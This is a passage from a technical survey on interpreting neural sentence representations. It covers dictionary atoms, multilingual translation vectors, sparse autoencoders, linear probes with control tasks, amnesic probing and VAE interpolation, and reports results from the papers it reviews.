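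In other cases the decomposition contained something the caption left out. The caption for a photograph of a keyboard with Lego figures described computer equipment, but the atoms were "keyboard" and "skateboarder". Another caption mentioned only a man in a suit and tie, while the atoms were "tie" and "scissors". Goh concluded that the vector contained the missing information and that the decoder had left out what it could not easily combine.

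This is plausible, and it would be a clear example of a vector containing information that the decoded text omits. But the method always uses a fixed number of atoms, so "skateboarder" may just be the closest match for a leftover part of the vector. Goh named the atoms himself and, for one photograph, discarded two with small weights as misclassifications. He did not report what proportion of the dictionary made sense, or what a dictionary of random directions would have produced.

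Goh called the decoder's omissions a "failure to synthesize" and found them surprisingly common. When he took weighted sums of the vectors for two unrelated sentences, the output changed abruptly, and usually one sentence or the other dominated, depending on the weights. He also combined an atom for statues with other atoms, and the decoder produced "a statue of a man riding a horse" instead of "a statue of a man riding a snowboard". The training data had no statue of a snowboarder, and he saw this behavior as a kind of common sense that limits creativity.

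The statue result is good evidence that the decoder uses the statue atom, because the word appeared when Goh added it. The horse shows how much the decoder's prior knowledge contributes to the rest. Other atoms changed the text in consistent ways. One turned things into "a group of" things. Another seemed to control the number of things, up to four, but it also turned "airplanes" into "knives", which he could not explain.

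### Mixing two languages

Translation researchers at Google saw a similar abruptness when they mixed languages. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2017), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained single networks to translate between several languages. A marker at the start of the input tells the network which language to write, and like any word it has a vector. They replaced it with a mixture,

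(1 − w) · (vector for Japanese) + w · (vector for Korean)

and increased w from 0 to 1. They had wondered whether some intermediate language would appear, but most of the time the output just switched from one language to the other near w = 0.5, perhaps because the decoder has learned that languages rarely mix within a sentence.

The printed examples are more complicated than that. For a sentence about nearing the centre of the earth, the output was Japanese at w = 0.56, a mixture of Japanese and Korean at 0.58, Korean in an unnatural word order at 0.60 and natural Korean at 0.70. An earlier, longer version of the paper (2016) includes a path from Russian to Belarusian that passes through Ukrainian. The whole sentence is in Ukrainian at w = 0.44, although nothing in the input specified that language. These are a few chosen sentences, but they suggest that a point between two vectors can have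 a definite effect of its own.

Johnson and colleagues also argued that their networks had learned a form of interlingua, a representation of meaning shared by all the languages. They based this partly on a network's ability to translate between two languages it had never seen paired. The table gives BLEU scores for translation from Portuguese to Spanish.

| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Separate networks, going through English | 30.91 |
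| Network trained directly on Portuguese to Spanish | 31.50 |
| Shared network, trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish | 21.62 |
| Shared network, trained on both pairs in both directions | 24.75 |

These networks can translate Portuguese into Spanish only if they represent Portuguese input in a way that the Spanish-writing part can use. This is easier because the two languages share many words and word pieces. A larger shared network scored only 9.14 when translating directly from Spanish to Japanese, about half of the 18.00 from going through English. Together, these results are decent evidence for some sharing, but the representations clearly still depended on the language.

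The other evidence was a three-dimensional t-SNE plot of the vectors that attention supplied to the decoder. Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean and translated each version into the other two languages, giving 444 translations. They recorded a vector at every output word, 9,978 in all. The vectors clustered by sentence, with all three source languages in the same cluster. They show a close-up of the cluster for a sentence saying that the stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km. The numerals in that sentence may look the same in all three languages, so shared symbols could account for some of the closeness.

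A similar picture of a Portuguese–Spanish network was less tidy. Many translations between the unseen pair formed a large region separate from the same sentences in the trained directions. The further a translation lay from its trained counterpart, the worse its quality tended to be, with a correlation of −0.42, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in quality. *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) describes a network with an extra component designed to produce vectors that don't depend on either language. This network translated between unseen pairs significantly better than the fully shared design, which suggests that sharing everything had not been enough to produce a true interlingua.

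### Atoms for sentences

In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) applied Goh's method to sentence encodings. They trained recurrent autoencoders with encodings of 500 numbers, one on more than 600,000 photo captions and another on more than 500,000 sentences of film dialogue. Using K-SVD, they then learned 2,000 atoms and described each encoding with 15 to 100 of them. They also trained "k-Sparse" autoencoders, which keep only the k largest numbers of each encoding and set the rest to zero before decoding, so the decoder has to learn to work from those few.

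They measured how alike an atom's sentences were instead of naming atoms by hand. For each atom (or each number, in the other networks), they took the ten sentences with the highest values and averaged the similarity of all 45 pairs. Their main measure of similarity is the negative of the Word Mover's Distance, which measures how much one sentence's words must change to match the other's. Replacing a word with a related one adds little to the distance. Scores closer to zero are better. They repeated this with ten sentences drawn at random from all those with a non-zero value, to see whether the pattern held beyond the top ten.

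| Encoding | Captions: top ten | Captions: random ten | Dialogue: top ten | Dialogue: random ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | −3.00 | −3.12 | −1.85 | −2.02 |
| K-SVD, 100 atoms each | −3.08 | −3.11 | −1.99 | −2.01 |
| K-SVD, 15 atoms each | −2.86 | −3.06 | −1.88 | −1.98 |
| k-Sparse, 15 numbers each | −2.86 | −3.01 | −1.76 | −1.98 |

Random pairs of sentences score −3.12 for captions and −2.06 for dialogue. K-SVD with 15 atoms did better than the ordinary encoding on captions but slightly worse on dialogue, and with 100 atoms it did worse on both. The improvement on captions is modest on Trifonov and colleagues' scale, where groups of captions with related subjects usually score between −2.8 and −2.2. Beyond the top ten, sentences that shared an atom were barely more alike than random pairs.

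The clearest groups may reflect words more than meanings. In the k-Sparse network, all ten top captions for one number contain the word "laying", whether they describe people on couches, cows under a tree or items on a surface. In two other groups, the shared words are "holding" and "water". We should expect this from an autoencoder, because a number that detects a word helps the decoder reproduce it.

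Splitting the encodings also lost information. When simple models were used to predict human ratings of sentence similarity, the correlation was 0.61 with the ordinary dialogue encodings, 0.33 with 15 K-SVD atoms and 0.55 with the k-Sparse encodings. The k-Sparse caption network rebuilt sentences loosely, turning "two cars parked on the sidewalk" into "two buses parked on the curb". It rebuilt a sentence about an open box containing four cucumbers as one about an open box that "makes delicious doughnuts".

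The recovery condition helps explain why K-SVD had a difficult task. Even if 2,000 atoms are spread as evenly as possible in 500 dimensions, the guarantee covers sums of at most 13 atoms, fewer than in any of these experiments. Recovery often works beyond that limit, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right atoms. Trifonov and colleagues interpreted the atoms by the sentences that activated them. Unlike Goh, they did not change an atom's weight and decode the result, so their experiment tests whether the atoms are readable but not whether the decoder uses them separately.

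### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Dictionary learning became popular again in 2023, when Trenton Bricken and colleagues used it to interpret the activations of a language model. They replaced K-SVD with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that computes

z = f(Wx + c) and x̂ = Dz + e

where x is an activation, f sets most of the numbers in z to zero, and the columns of D are the atoms, now usually called features. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping z sparse, often by adding a penalty on the sum of its numbers. Where matching pursuit searches for atoms step by step, this encoder needs only one multiplication and a threshold.

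The Stanford AI Lab quotes two reasons for the switch to sparse autoencoders. They could handle much larger datasets, and Bricken and colleagues worried that the older methods might be "too strong", finding features that are present in the activations but that the model can't read or use. A simple encoder makes this problem less likely but can't rule it out.

The older methods can now be used at a similar scale. Valentin and colleagues reduced the time K-SVD needs for 2.6 million activations from an estimated 30 days to about 8 minutes. K-SVD was competitive with sparse autoencoders on most of six standard measures, though short descriptions generated by a language model fitted its atoms less well. Valentin and colleagues suggest that both methods may be near the limit of what is possible on these measures. However, similar scores don't show that either method has found what the network uses.

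Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data built from known directions. They found that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct vectors well even when almost all the directions it learns are wrong. They made vectors of 100 numbers by adding about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200, some of which occurred much more often than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When every direction was equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others found 3 of the 3,200.

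They then trained sparse autoencoders on real language models with some of the parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on how easily people or models could describe the features (0.87 against 0.90), and just as well on making targeted changes to what the model knows (0.73 against 0.72). One of the restricted versions still had a good deal of room to learn, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start, and this slightly weakens the comparison. Even so, we can't conclude from a high score on these tests that a dictionary is the model's own. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that sparse autoencoders which function similarly need not contain the same features.

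More direct evidence comes from removing a feature and seeing how the output changes, much as Balogh did with single numbers in 1994. Seonglae Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, did this with features that respond to a single word. Removing them significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer they tested, so the models use many of these directions. How much a feature mattered depended on which family of autoencoders had found it, even within the same language model. With one family, the word returned to near its old rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time, as if other directions carried the same information.

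Single-word features are the easiest case, and they made up at most 1.5 per cent of a layer's features by the study's main criteria. Grammar is a harder case. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70m, a small language model, some of the features that are active on plural nouns have no effect on the verb's form when researchers alter them.

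## 2016 to 2021: Classifiers that test what an encoding holds

Decoded text reflects the decoder as well as the vector, and by 2016 many people who used sentence vectors had no decoder. They trained an encoder and a decoder together, discarded the decoder and used the encoder's vectors for other tasks, such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A high score on such a task shows that the vectors are useful, but not what information makes them useful. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) proposed using a probe to test for one simple property at a time, much as Blank and colleagues had done with their detectors in 1991.

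The simplest probe is linear. From an encoding v it computes

p = softmax(Av + b)

where A is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and b is a list of offsets. Training adjusts only A and b, not the encoder. The simplest baseline for the probe's accuracy is the score for always giving the commonest answer. A more flexible probe has a hidden layer of units between v and the answer. It can find information that no weighted sum would reveal, but it can also work out more of the answer for itself.

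### Length, words and word order

Adi and colleagues compared an LSTM autoencoder with a much cruder method that averages a sentence's word vectors and so ignores word order. They trained both on a million Wikipedia sentences, with vectors of 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 numbers. Their probes had one hidden layer and used 200,000 of the sentences the encoders had been trained on, so the results are a best case for the encodings.

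One probe predicted which of eight length ranges the sentence fell into. Always choosing the most common range would be right 20.1 per cent of the time. A second probe took the sentence's vector and a word's vector, and predicted whether the word was in the sentence. A third took the vectors of two words from the sentence and predicted which came first. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time on the last two tasks.

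The autoencoder did well on length (82 to 87 per cent when its vectors had enough numbers) and on order (91 per cent with 1,000 numbers). But averaged word vectors with only 100 or 300 numbers were much better at detecting words. The averages also reached 45 to 65 per cent on length and 70 per cent on order, which is surprising because averaging records neither.

Both results can be explained without assuming that the encoder was designed to store length or order. If each of the d numbers in a word vector varies independently around zero with variance s², the average of n such vectors has an expected squared length of ds²/n. A five-word sentence therefore gets a vector with about four times the squared length of a twenty-word sentence's, and the probe can use this to estimate n. The probe can also guess word order from the words themselves, because some words usually come before others in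 English. When Adi and colleagues withheld the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, its accuracy was about 3 points lower than with the averages. The drop was much larger relative to the autoencoder's vectors, so those vectors did record order.

The autoencoder's score for detecting words peaked with encodings of 750 dimensions and fell at 1,000, although the BLEU score of its reconstructions kept rising. Adi and colleagues suspected that the decoder had become a good enough language model to produce better reconstructions from encodings that held less information about the words.

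They also shuffled the words of every sentence and encoded the results with the same autoencoder. The probes did about as well as before on all three tasks, but the BLEU score of the 1,000-number network's reconstructions fell from 32.5 to 8.2. When Blank and colleagues' network failed on ungrammatical sentences, it was unclear whether the encoder or the decoder was at fault. Here the decoder seems to be much of the problem, because the vectors still held word order that it failed to reproduce. With skip-thought vectors, by contrast, shuffling lowered the length probe's accuracy from 82.1 to 68.2 per cent, so that encoder had adapted to normal English word order.

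### Ten properties of a sentence

In 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight tested whether translation encoders learn the grammar of the source language, using probes for properties such as the tense of the main verb and the sequence of phrases at the top level of the sentence. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues extended this to ten tasks in *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018), whose title takes up Mooney's complaint. They were not sure that the earlier tense test had used different verbs in its training and test sentences. A probe trained on "walked" as a past-tense verb can classify that word correctly without detecting past tense in general. In their own tests of tense and number, no target word form appeared in both sets.

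Each task had 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, all from novels. The table shows accuracy in per cent for averaged word vectors and for a bidirectional LSTM encoder that keeps the largest value of each vector component across the sentence. The untrained version of the encoder has random weights but uses pretrained word vectors.

| Task | Commonest answer | Averaged word vectors | Untrained | Autoencoder | English–French translation |
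|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length (6 ranges) | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 99.1 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words it contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 17.5 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 45.5 | 51.7 |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 81.9 |
| Are two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 89.5 |
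| Is the subject plural? | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 90.3 |
| Is the object plural? | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 89.1 |
| Is one noun or verb replaced? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Are two clauses swapped? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.7 | 75.4 |

An accuracy of 89.5 per cent on tense is weak evidence of grammatical knowledge, because averaged word vectors reach 89.1 per cent. Conneau and colleagues found that in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb had the most common tense in the sentence. A probe can therefore do very well without finding the main verb.

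Training on translation helped most on probes that tested grammar. Compared with the untrained network, it raised accuracy by 10 points on top-level phrases and by 7 on whether the object was singular or plural. Autoencoder training helped less. This gives some support to the idea that translation makes an encoder represent more than a string of words, although the gains over random weights are much smaller than the gains over guessing.

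The autoencoder scored a surprisingly low 17.5 per cent on word content, while the untrained network scored 88.8 per cent. The autoencoder's decoder has to reproduce the words, so training should have kept them in the vector. For this task, Conneau and colleagues used a linear probe, which had consistently done better than one with a hidden layer. They suggested that the autoencoder stores words in a complicated form that the probe can't easily extract, so a low score doesn't show that the information is absent.

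High scores can also be misleading. An automatic parser supplied the labels for the grammar tasks, and a linguist who checked 200 sentences per task judged 88.0 per cent of the subject labels correct. An encoder trained to write out the same parser's trees scored 95.1 per cent on that task, evidently because it had learned the parser's mistakes.

Conneau and colleagues also tracked the probes' scores while the translation networks trained. Most scores levelled off early and accuracy at predicting sentence length fell, even though BLEU kept rising. Across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector, higher accuracy at identifying a sentence's words correlated with better scores on every standard task they tried, such as judging sentiment or similarity. Those tasks evidently depend a good deal on which words a sentence contains.

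### Do better translators have better vectors?

If translation forces a vector to capture meaning, as Sutskever and colleagues had argued, then networks that translate better should have better vectors. Cífka and Bojar (2018), in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?*, tested this directly. The best translators used attention and had no single vector to examine, so Cífka and Bojar designed a network that has both. If the rows of H are the encoder's states for the individual words, the network computes

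M = AH and C = BM

Each row of A contains the weights for one average of the word states. These averages are called heads, and their number is fixed, so M has the same size for every sentence and can serve as the sentence's encoding. The decoder uses a second set of weights, B, to choose among the rows of M for each word it writes.

The table shows some of their English–Czech networks, trained on 57 million sentence pairs. Accuracy is the average over ten classification tasks, including sentiment, question type and whether one sentence follows from another. Similarity is the average correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs.

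| Network | BLEU | Accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value of each number | 5.4 | 73.0 | 0.60 |
| Final state, given to the decoder once | 10.8 | 73.2 | 0.60 |
| Final state, given at every step | 15.5 | 74.4 | 0.60 |
| New design, 1 head | 14.8 | 73.4 | 0.54 |
| New design, 4 heads | 17.1 | 70.8 | 0.39 |
| New design, 8 heads | 18.4 | 70.0 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary attention, no sentence vector | 22.2 | – | – |
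| Averaged word vectors, no translation | – | 75.8 | 0.59 |

Most of their measures of the vectors went down as BLEU went up, with an average correlation of −0.57. The pattern was weaker for English–German networks trained on a small set of photo captions. Cífka and Bojar speculated that the cause was the training objective, which rewards exact words in exact positions. A network that can follow the source sentence superficially will do so, and this objective does little to make it represent the sentence's meaning.

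The heads seem to account for much of the effect. They divided each sentence into stretches of roughly equal length rather than into units such as subject and object. Making a sentence passive moves its subject to another stretch, and so to another part of the vector, which gives the active and passive versions quite different encodings even though they mean the same thing. Among the five Czech networks with only one summary of the sentence, BLEU and accuracy rose together, with a correlation of about 0.6, but five networks are too few to establish a trend.

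So the experiment doesn't prove that translation and meaning conflict in general, but it does weaken the argument from translation. Among the single-summary networks, raising the BLEU score from 5.4 to 15.5 increased accuracy by only 1.4 points, and no translation network matched the accuracy of averaged word vectors. These results are compatible with the grammar that Conneau and colleagues found in translation encoders. Choosing the right French or Czech endings requires grammar, but the standard tasks depend heavily on the words, and translation training had made words harder to read from the vector.

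### Encoders with random weights

The untrained networks had done surprisingly well in Conneau's tests, so Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, built three encoders from pretrained word vectors and random weights. The first multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, ignoring word order. The second was an LSTM with random weights, and the third was an echo state network, a simpler recurrent network with fixed random connections. All three produced vectors of 4,096 numbers, and only the linear classifier on top was trained.

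Over ten standard tasks, the best random encoder for each task averaged 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on a large set of human-labelled sentence pairs. It averaged 0.4 points above skip-thought vectors, whose encoder had taken about a month to train, though this comparison is slightly unfair because skip-thought used older word vectors. When Wieting and Kiela also randomized the word vectors, scores fell by an average of 5.4 points. Much of the information a classifier extracts from a sentence vector was evidently already in the word vectors, and a large random network preserves it in a form that a linear classifier can use.

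Training mattered more when the answer depended on word order. On the tense probe, the random encoders scored between 86.3 and 86.6 per cent, against 86.8 for InferSent and 90.2 for skip-thought. On the probe for swapped clauses, the encoder that ignored word order scored 54.1 per cent, the random LSTM 63.1 and skip-thought 68.9. The 5.8-point gap between skip-thought and the random LSTM is the relevant measure of what skip-thought learned, because both read the words in order.

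Wieting and Kiela did not reproduce one of Conneau and colleagues' results. Conneau's group had found that an untrained LSTM detected replaced nouns and verbs with 73.3 per cent accuracy, which they attributed to a helpful bias in the architecture. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7 per cent, no better than guessing. They don't explain the difference, but elsewhere they describe a fault that might. Programs add blank padding so that sentences processed together have the same length, and some earlier code included this padding when it took the largest value at each position across a sentence's word vectors. This altered the vectors of only some sentences. In one set of film reviews, 91 per cent of the altered sentences were positive, so a classifier could use the alteration to predict sentiment. Neither group tested whether the padding also affected the replaced-word task, but in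 Conneau's experiments only the encoders that took largest values did well on it.

### When the probe learns the answer itself

A random encoder shows how much a probe can do without a trained encoder. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined how much the probe does by itself. They used ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence its own vector, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

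For comparison, Hewitt and Liang invented a control task. They assigned every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by recognising the word from its vector and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

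| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. Much of its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task might therefore come from memorising which words are usually nouns. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

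Selectivity can also change which vectors look best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 per cent, its second layer 96.6 and an untrained network 96.3. The second layer was barely more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang concluded that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on information the network has drawn from context. They also describe 2018 experiments by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman, in which an untrained network nearly matched trained ones until the probe had fewer examples to learn from, since memorising words takes more examples than learning a general pattern.

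Other researchers accepted the need for controls but disputed this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe built from a language model's own prompts, which scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. Judged by selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared, although a separate test had suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that the vectors may still contribute when the labels are random. That seems right, since a vector that clearly identifies its word makes the control task easier for any probe.

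*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring a probe's effort as well as its accuracy. Suppose two people have the same vectors, but only one has the labels. The description length is the number of bits that person must send for the other to recover every label, including the bits needed to convey the probe. A probe that has memorised thousands of separate words takes many bits to convey, even if it makes no mistakes.

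The control task is also hard to apply to encodings of whole sentences. It relies on the same words appearing in training and testing, but most sentences occur only once, and a classifier cannot predict a random label for a sentence it has not seen. Random encoders therefore remain the more practical comparison for sentence encodings.

### Removing what the probe finds

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is easy to read, not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information and measured how much worse the network performed. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides.

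Their method begins with an ordinary linear probe. If the probe relies on a direction w of length 1, they replace each vector v with

v′ = v − (w · v)w

which leaves nothing along w for the probe to read. A new probe may find the same property along other directions, so they train one and remove those too. They continue until no linear probe does more than one point better than always giving the commonest answer. Then BERT's last step predicts the word from what remains.

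Deleting part of a vector may harm a model's performance whatever that part contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random as a control. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent before any removal, and the table shows its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
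|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The part-of-speech results are the most convincing. Removing the directions that revealed the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by about 4. The result for grammatical roles is much weaker, because the method removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, which would have removed almost any other information too. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct roles back and retrained the output layer, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 per cent, so they accepted that the removal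 had taken other information.

A probe could easily find where phrases start and end, yet removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy barely correlated with the damage caused by removal, although six is a small number. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end.

In that test, however, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it needed to do little more than copy it. In a second test the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, and accuracy started at 57.7 per cent. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2, compared with 57.5 and 57.3 for random removal. The phrase boundaries may therefore have mattered slightly after all. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, so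 a network could still use the same information in another form.

Removing or changing information is now the usual test of whether a network uses it, but it is difficult to change only one thing. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which examines how language models explain their answers, reports this problem in its own experiment. The prompts included a supposed expert's opinion in favour of one option, and the experiment switched that opinion to a different option to see how the explanation changed. The answer to be explained stayed the same, so the new opinion also contradicted it. Separating the effect of naming another option from the effect of disagreeing with the answer would take a different design.

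## 2017 to 2026: Whether a smooth path comes from the vector or the decoder

Interpolation changes every number in a vector at once, so it can't isolate a single property the way a removal experiment tries to. If the sentences it produces are fluent and seem to change gradually, one explanation is that the encoder has arranged sentences by meaning, so a point halfway between two encodings represents a meaning halfway between theirs. A rival explanation is that the decoder is a good enough language model to write a plausible sentence from almost any vector, as Bowman and colleagues' decoder did after posterior collapse.

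A smooth path could also come from both. The vector might determine a few things, such as the opening words, while the decoder determines the rest of the sentence.

### A common sentence in the middle

Suppose a decoder can output only three sentences and always outputs the one with the highest score. On the straight path from the encoding of sentence A (t = 0) to the encoding of sentence B (t = 1), A scores 1 − t and B scores t. Sentence C, a very common one such as "he didn't know what to say", scores 0.6 for every vector. The decoder then outputs A until t = 0.4, C from 0.4 to 0.6, and B after that.

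The decoder writes C because C is common and the vectors in the middle don't strongly favour A or B. The meaning of C plays no part, even though the output looks like a gradual change from A to B. If C scored 0.4, it would never appear, because either A or B always scores at least 0.5. The output would jump from A to B at t = 0.5, much like the sudden switches Goh saw in his captions. The encodings of A and B are the same in both versions, so the difference between the smooth path and the abrupt one comes entirely from the decoder.

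The toy case also suggests a test. C has the same score for every vector, so it should also turn up in the middle of paths between unrelated pairs of sentences. We wouldn't expect that of a sentence whose meaning lies between those of A and B.

Whether C appears also depends on the shape of the path. On a straight line between two typical encodings of a VAE, the vectors in the middle are unusually short. Spherical interpolation, a method familiar from work on images, avoids this by following an arc:

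z(t) = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] z₁ + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] z₂

where θ is the angle between z₁ and z₂. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and for θ = 90° the two weights are cos(90°·t) and sin(90°·t). In the toy case, the scores of A and B equal the weights of their encodings in the mixture. At the midpoint of the arc, both are therefore about 0.71 instead of 0.5. That is more than C's 0.6, so C disappears and the output jumps straight from A to B.

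The two midpoints lie in the same direction, but the one on the arc is 1.41 times as long. A shorter vector has less influence on the scores, so the output depends more on the decoder itself. Real decoders are more complicated, but decoding both midpoints would be an easy way to see how much of a middle sentence depends on the vector's length alone. Following the arc makes sense if the encodings fill the prior of a VAE, but nothing in a plain autoencoder's training gives its encodings a typical length worth preserving.

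### First words and sentence length

Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, questioned the claim that a VAE's vector captures properties of the whole sentence, such as its topic or style. They trained VAEs on news stories, Amazon and Yelp reviews, and questions from Yahoo, with about 100,000 training texts from each source. To prevent posterior collapse, they used a method called free bits, which changes the loss to

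max(KL, λ) − E[log p(x | z)]

The encoder can then store up to λ nats without penalty. They set λ to 2 or 8 nats (about 2.9 or 11.5 bits).

They then looked at where in the sentence this information helped. For each word position i, they compared the VAE's reconstruction loss r(i) with the loss of a plain language model of the same size:

relative gain at i = max(r_LM(i) − r(i), 0) / r_LM(i)

The decoder receives the correct previous words during this test, so information about the first word can't help it predict the second. A gain at position i must come from information about word i or the words after it. Bosc and Vincent argue that most of it concerns word i itself, because words further apart are less closely related.

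For 15-word sentences, the gains were concentrated at the beginning and end. With 8 nats, the loss on the first words and near the end was around half that of the language model. A gain near the end mostly reflects knowledge of the sentence's length. In the Yelp reviews, for example, the last token before the end-of-sentence symbol is a punctuation mark, so predicting its position is the same as predicting the length. With only 2 nats, the Yelp VAE did slightly worse than the language model on the middle words.

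Bosc and Vincent also decoded whole texts and counted how often the first word and the length matched the original. They compared the results with a hypothetical baseline in which the vector stored only the text's label (its topic or sentiment) and the decoder always chose the most common first word and length for that label. The table gives the percentage of matches.

| Texts | First word: VAE | First word: label only | Length: VAE | Length: label only |
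|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 29.6 | 12.9 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 42.4 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Yahoo questions | 56.6 | 11.3 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 53.0 | 14.1 | 33.7 | 9.7 |

The VAE recovered the first word two to five times as often as the label alone would allow. This doesn't quite prove that it memorises words, because a vector that recorded a global property, such as "this is a question asking for a reason", would also help most at the first word. Once the decoder has "why", it can infer the rest of that information from it.

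A change to the training gives better evidence. Bosc and Vincent trained an encoder with a decoder that ignores word order and predicts the same word probabilities at every position. They then discarded this decoder, froze the encoder and trained an ordinary recurrent decoder on its vectors. On Yahoo, the first word of the reconstruction matched the original 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for the same type of encoder trained in the usual way. But the reconstructions kept the topic more often, with topic agreement scoring 27.1 instead of 22.9. Evidently, information about first words had been taking up capacity in the vectors that could have been used for the topic. The new model fit the data slightly worse, with a perplexity of 50.0 instead of 48.6.

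Replacing the recurrent encoder with one that ignores word order made almost no further difference, so what the vector stored depended mainly on the decoder it was trained with. Bosc and Vincent suggest that a left-to-right decoder makes its largest early errors on the first words, when it has little context, and that this pushes the encoder to store those words.

If a vector mostly records how a sentence begins and how long it is, a path between two vectors will move from one opening to another while the decoder fills in a suitable continuation for each. The sentences along the path can then look orderly even though they aren't arranged by meaning. One path in Bowman's experiments went through "it was dark and cold" to "it was my turn", which have little in common besides their opening words.

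Bosc and Vincent also found that a probe on the encoder's mean μ can detect sentiment that has no effect on the generated text. In a Yelp VAE with a KL close to zero, a classifier could recover the sentiment from μ with a score of 81.5 per cent, but it did no better than guessing from the noisy vectors z that the decoder receives. A classifier can magnify tiny differences between the means, but the noise obscures them before they reach the decoder.

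### Gaps between the encodings

A path may also cross regions where the encoder places no sentences. In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) proposed that VAEs trained on text have many such gaps. The decoder has not been trained to decode vectors from these gaps, where q(z), the average of the encoder's distributions for the training sentences, is very low.

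They trained a VAE with 80 numbers per encoding on Yelp reviews and found that one of these numbers alone predicted the sentiment with about 75 per cent accuracy. Changing this number by one standard deviation before decoding usually left the sentiment unchanged. Moving it to the most extreme value in the training data reversed the sentiment but lost the content. A complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and the food "in charlotte".

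For 1,000 test sentences, they measured −log q(z) before and after the change. The larger the change, the less probable the vector became. This is weak evidence for gaps, because moving far enough in any direction reaches an improbable region even in a space without gaps. In a standard normal distribution, for example, moving one number from 0 to 4 raises −log p(z) by 8 nats. The measure would also not detect the problem with straight lines, because the short vectors in the middle of a line have a higher density under the prior than typical vectors do. Short vectors are rare only because there is so little space near the centre.

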